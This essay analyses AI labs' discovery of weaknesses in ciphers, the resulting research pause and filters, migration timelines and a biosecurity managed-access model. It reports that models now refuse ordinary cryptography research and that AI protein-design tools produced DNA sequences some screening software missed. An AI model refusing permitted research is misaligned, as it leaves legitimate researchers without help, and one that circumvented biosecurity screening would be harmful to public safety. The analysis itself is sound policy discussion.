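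Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants AI companies to report dangerous results to the government and give defenders time to respond. But she argues against restricting the research itself, because people trust a cipher after many capable researchers have tried and failed to break it. Stopping those attempts would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard among cryptographers.

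Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement in support of continued testing, although both had reportedly paused such research. They also wrote that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". This suggests that they were less content with the pause than Altman's remarks imply.

Soghoian expects restrictions to fail because foreign companies would carry on the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. His argument is probably right over several years but less convincing over several months, which may be all the time defenders need to protect their most important systems. The restrictions could also fail within the United States, since an American with a capable open-weight model can run it without Anthropic's filters.

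Researchers who object to the pause mostly worry about losing time. Reuters' sources said that researchers were frustrated to be at a virtual standstill while everyone was worried about old algorithms. One source said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months while Chinese models were perhaps only 90 days behind. If the same gap applied to cryptography research, the pause would have cut a 90-day lead to about 30 days. This estimate probably overstates the loss, because the companies could keep improving their general models during the pause and resume the work with better ones.

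AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and clearance requirements could bar some foreign cryptographers from reading their own work once the government classified it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or assign the research to Americans.

Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, is more concerned about university researchers. Some of his colleagues say that models now refuse to help with ordinary research that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, start-ups and independent researchers to lose access, and some good students to study elsewhere. The filters could also hinder engineers trying to understand the weaknesses and design replacements. Anthropic expects the new rules to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, or about one in 17,000. But cryptographers are a tiny fraction of its customers,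 so the rules could still seriously disrupt their work.

Grubbs also fears that the NSA will gain the control over academic cryptography that it failed to get between the 1970s and the 1990s. The agency would not need to censor a paper if researchers could no longer use the best tools to write it. Grubbs made this forecast when Anthropic's policy was only hours old.

### How long the secret would have to last

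Secrecy about the weaknesses protects people fully only if:

days until defenders finish migrating ≤ days until a rival rediscovers the weakness

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems by the end of June 2027, 207 days after their statement. If they had found the weaknesses on the day of the statement and a rival was 90 days behind, the rival would find them on 5 March, and the companies would be exposed for the remaining 117 days. They intend to move their most critical systems earlier, so not everything would be exposed for that long.

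The companies found the weaknesses earlier, but they have withheld the dates. The table also shows the results if they had found them 60 days before the statement, and if the rival's lag were eight months (240 days), as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last column uses the end of 2029 for organisations that take longer, based on Google's earlier target of 2029 for its own systems.

| Rival's lag | When the companies found the weakness | Days exposed before July 2027 | Days exposed before 2030 |
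|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5 December 2026 | 117 | 1,032 |
| 90 days | 60 days earlier | 177 | 1,092 |
| 240 days | 5 December 2026 | 0 | 882 |
| 240 days | 60 days earlier | 27 | 942 |

Secrecy could therefore protect the two companies almost completely if the longer lag is right, but it could not protect the wider internet under either assumption, because many organisations will be slower than Google. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the US government to finish the move, whereas Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Some equipment can't be updated to use the new encryption, so its owners will have to replace it.

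These are lags in general ability, and rediscovering a particular weakness could take more or less time. The companies used unreleased models, so the true lag may be longer than 90 days. A rival would also have to choose the right problem and use enough compute on it. But the rival now knows that a weakness exists, just as Dobson and Selden knew that a bomb could be built. It can also read the same NSA guidance that Valsorda read, and a spy could eliminate the lag altogether.

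Partial protection is still worth having. Had the companies published their methods on 5 December, attackers could have started work at once, and the companies would have been exposed for up to 207 days instead of 117. On the other hand, publication might persuade other organisations to hurry. It would reduce the total exposure if:

days by which publication speeds up migration > days that secrecy would delay a rival

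With a 90-day lag, publication would have to bring migration forward by more than 90 days. That would be hard for a company that already plans to finish in seven months. It is more plausible for one that would otherwise take three years, since it can't judge from vague official warnings how urgent migration is.

The comparison is too favourable to publication because it treats every exposed day as equally dangerous. A foreign intelligence service that rediscovers the weakness will probably keep it secret and use it against selected targets, whereas publication would let criminals everywhere try it. For now, the case for withholding the methods seems stronger than the case for publishing them. The government could still name the affected algorithms, which would help organisations decide what to replace first and give attackers much less help than the methods would. Naming the algorithms would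 add little to what Prince has already advised people to assume.

Migrating to new encryption also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. If a rival records a diplomatic message today and learns to break its encryption in March, an upgrade at the embassy in June won't protect that message, even if it must stay secret for ten years. Migration can still protect digital signatures, which prove who sent a file, because an attacker gains little by forging one after everyone has stopped accepting the old method. Organisations with long-lived secrets therefore have the most reason to migrate before they know the details of the attack.

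### What AI changes

Scientists have withheld dangerous results before, but AI gives them less time to decide. By the summer of 2026, a publishable attack on a cipher took a week of computing and cost about $100,000, so a company can attack many ciphers at once and keep trying as its models improve. Defenders can't replace a cipher every week, so a policy that handles one discovery well may fail when there are many.

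Several laboratories are also likely to find the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic found their weaknesses separately, and in July three independent efforts produced attacks on three families of ciphers within days of one another. If n laboratories each have a chance p of rediscovering a secret in any month, then:

chance that the secret lasts t months = (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

Suppose each rival laboratory has a 5% chance of finding the same weakness in any given month. The secret then has a 70% chance of lasting seven months if there is one rival, and a 34% chance if there are three. These figures are invented, and they treat the laboratories as independent. In practice, laboratories read the same papers and use similar models, so if one finds a weakness, the others are more likely to be close.

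Private companies are now the first to hold such discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI have customers in many countries, foreign employees and commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do. They and the government choose who hears about a weakness early. Cloudflare received a briefing, and British officials confirmed the discovery within a day of the NSA's notice, but smaller companies and most other governments had to rely on hints. The academic cryptographers who could best explain the problem have largely kept quiet. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to more information if they speak.

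AI companies also control the tools that other researchers use. In the 1980s the NSA could ask a mathematician not to publish, but it didn't control the tools the mathematician worked with. An AI company can now use a single update to stop all its customers from using its model for a kind of research. Such a restriction is easier to reverse than a publication, which helps if the company has misjudged the danger, but it also affects people who have discovered nothing and don't plan to publish.

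### Managed access in biology

Biologists have tried a compromise between full publication and secrecy. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), found that AI design tools could produce sequences that some of this software missed. The Microsoft-led team first told the software's developers and government officials in confidence. Several developers improved their products, and the researchers then described the problem and the results in *Science*.

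The researchers left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Scientists can apply to see the material, and the organisation checks who they are, where they work and why they want it. Access comes in tiers, so someone who needs only the less dangerous material doesn't receive the rest.

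Improving the screening software was much easier than replacing internet encryption, because a small number of developers could update most of the software within months. The updated versions still missed some sequences. Limiting the material to approved scientists also depends on reviewers judging applicants correctly, and reviewers cannot prevent an approved scientist from passing it on.

A similar arrangement for cryptography would let approved researchers at universities and smaller companies, including those outside the United States, check the findings and work on replacements. An independent organisation would have less reason than the NSA to keep a weakness for its own use, though it might have more trouble keeping out foreign spies. The biologists also agreed in advance that the organisation holding their material could release it once it was no longer dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI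 have announced no date or condition for publishing their findings.
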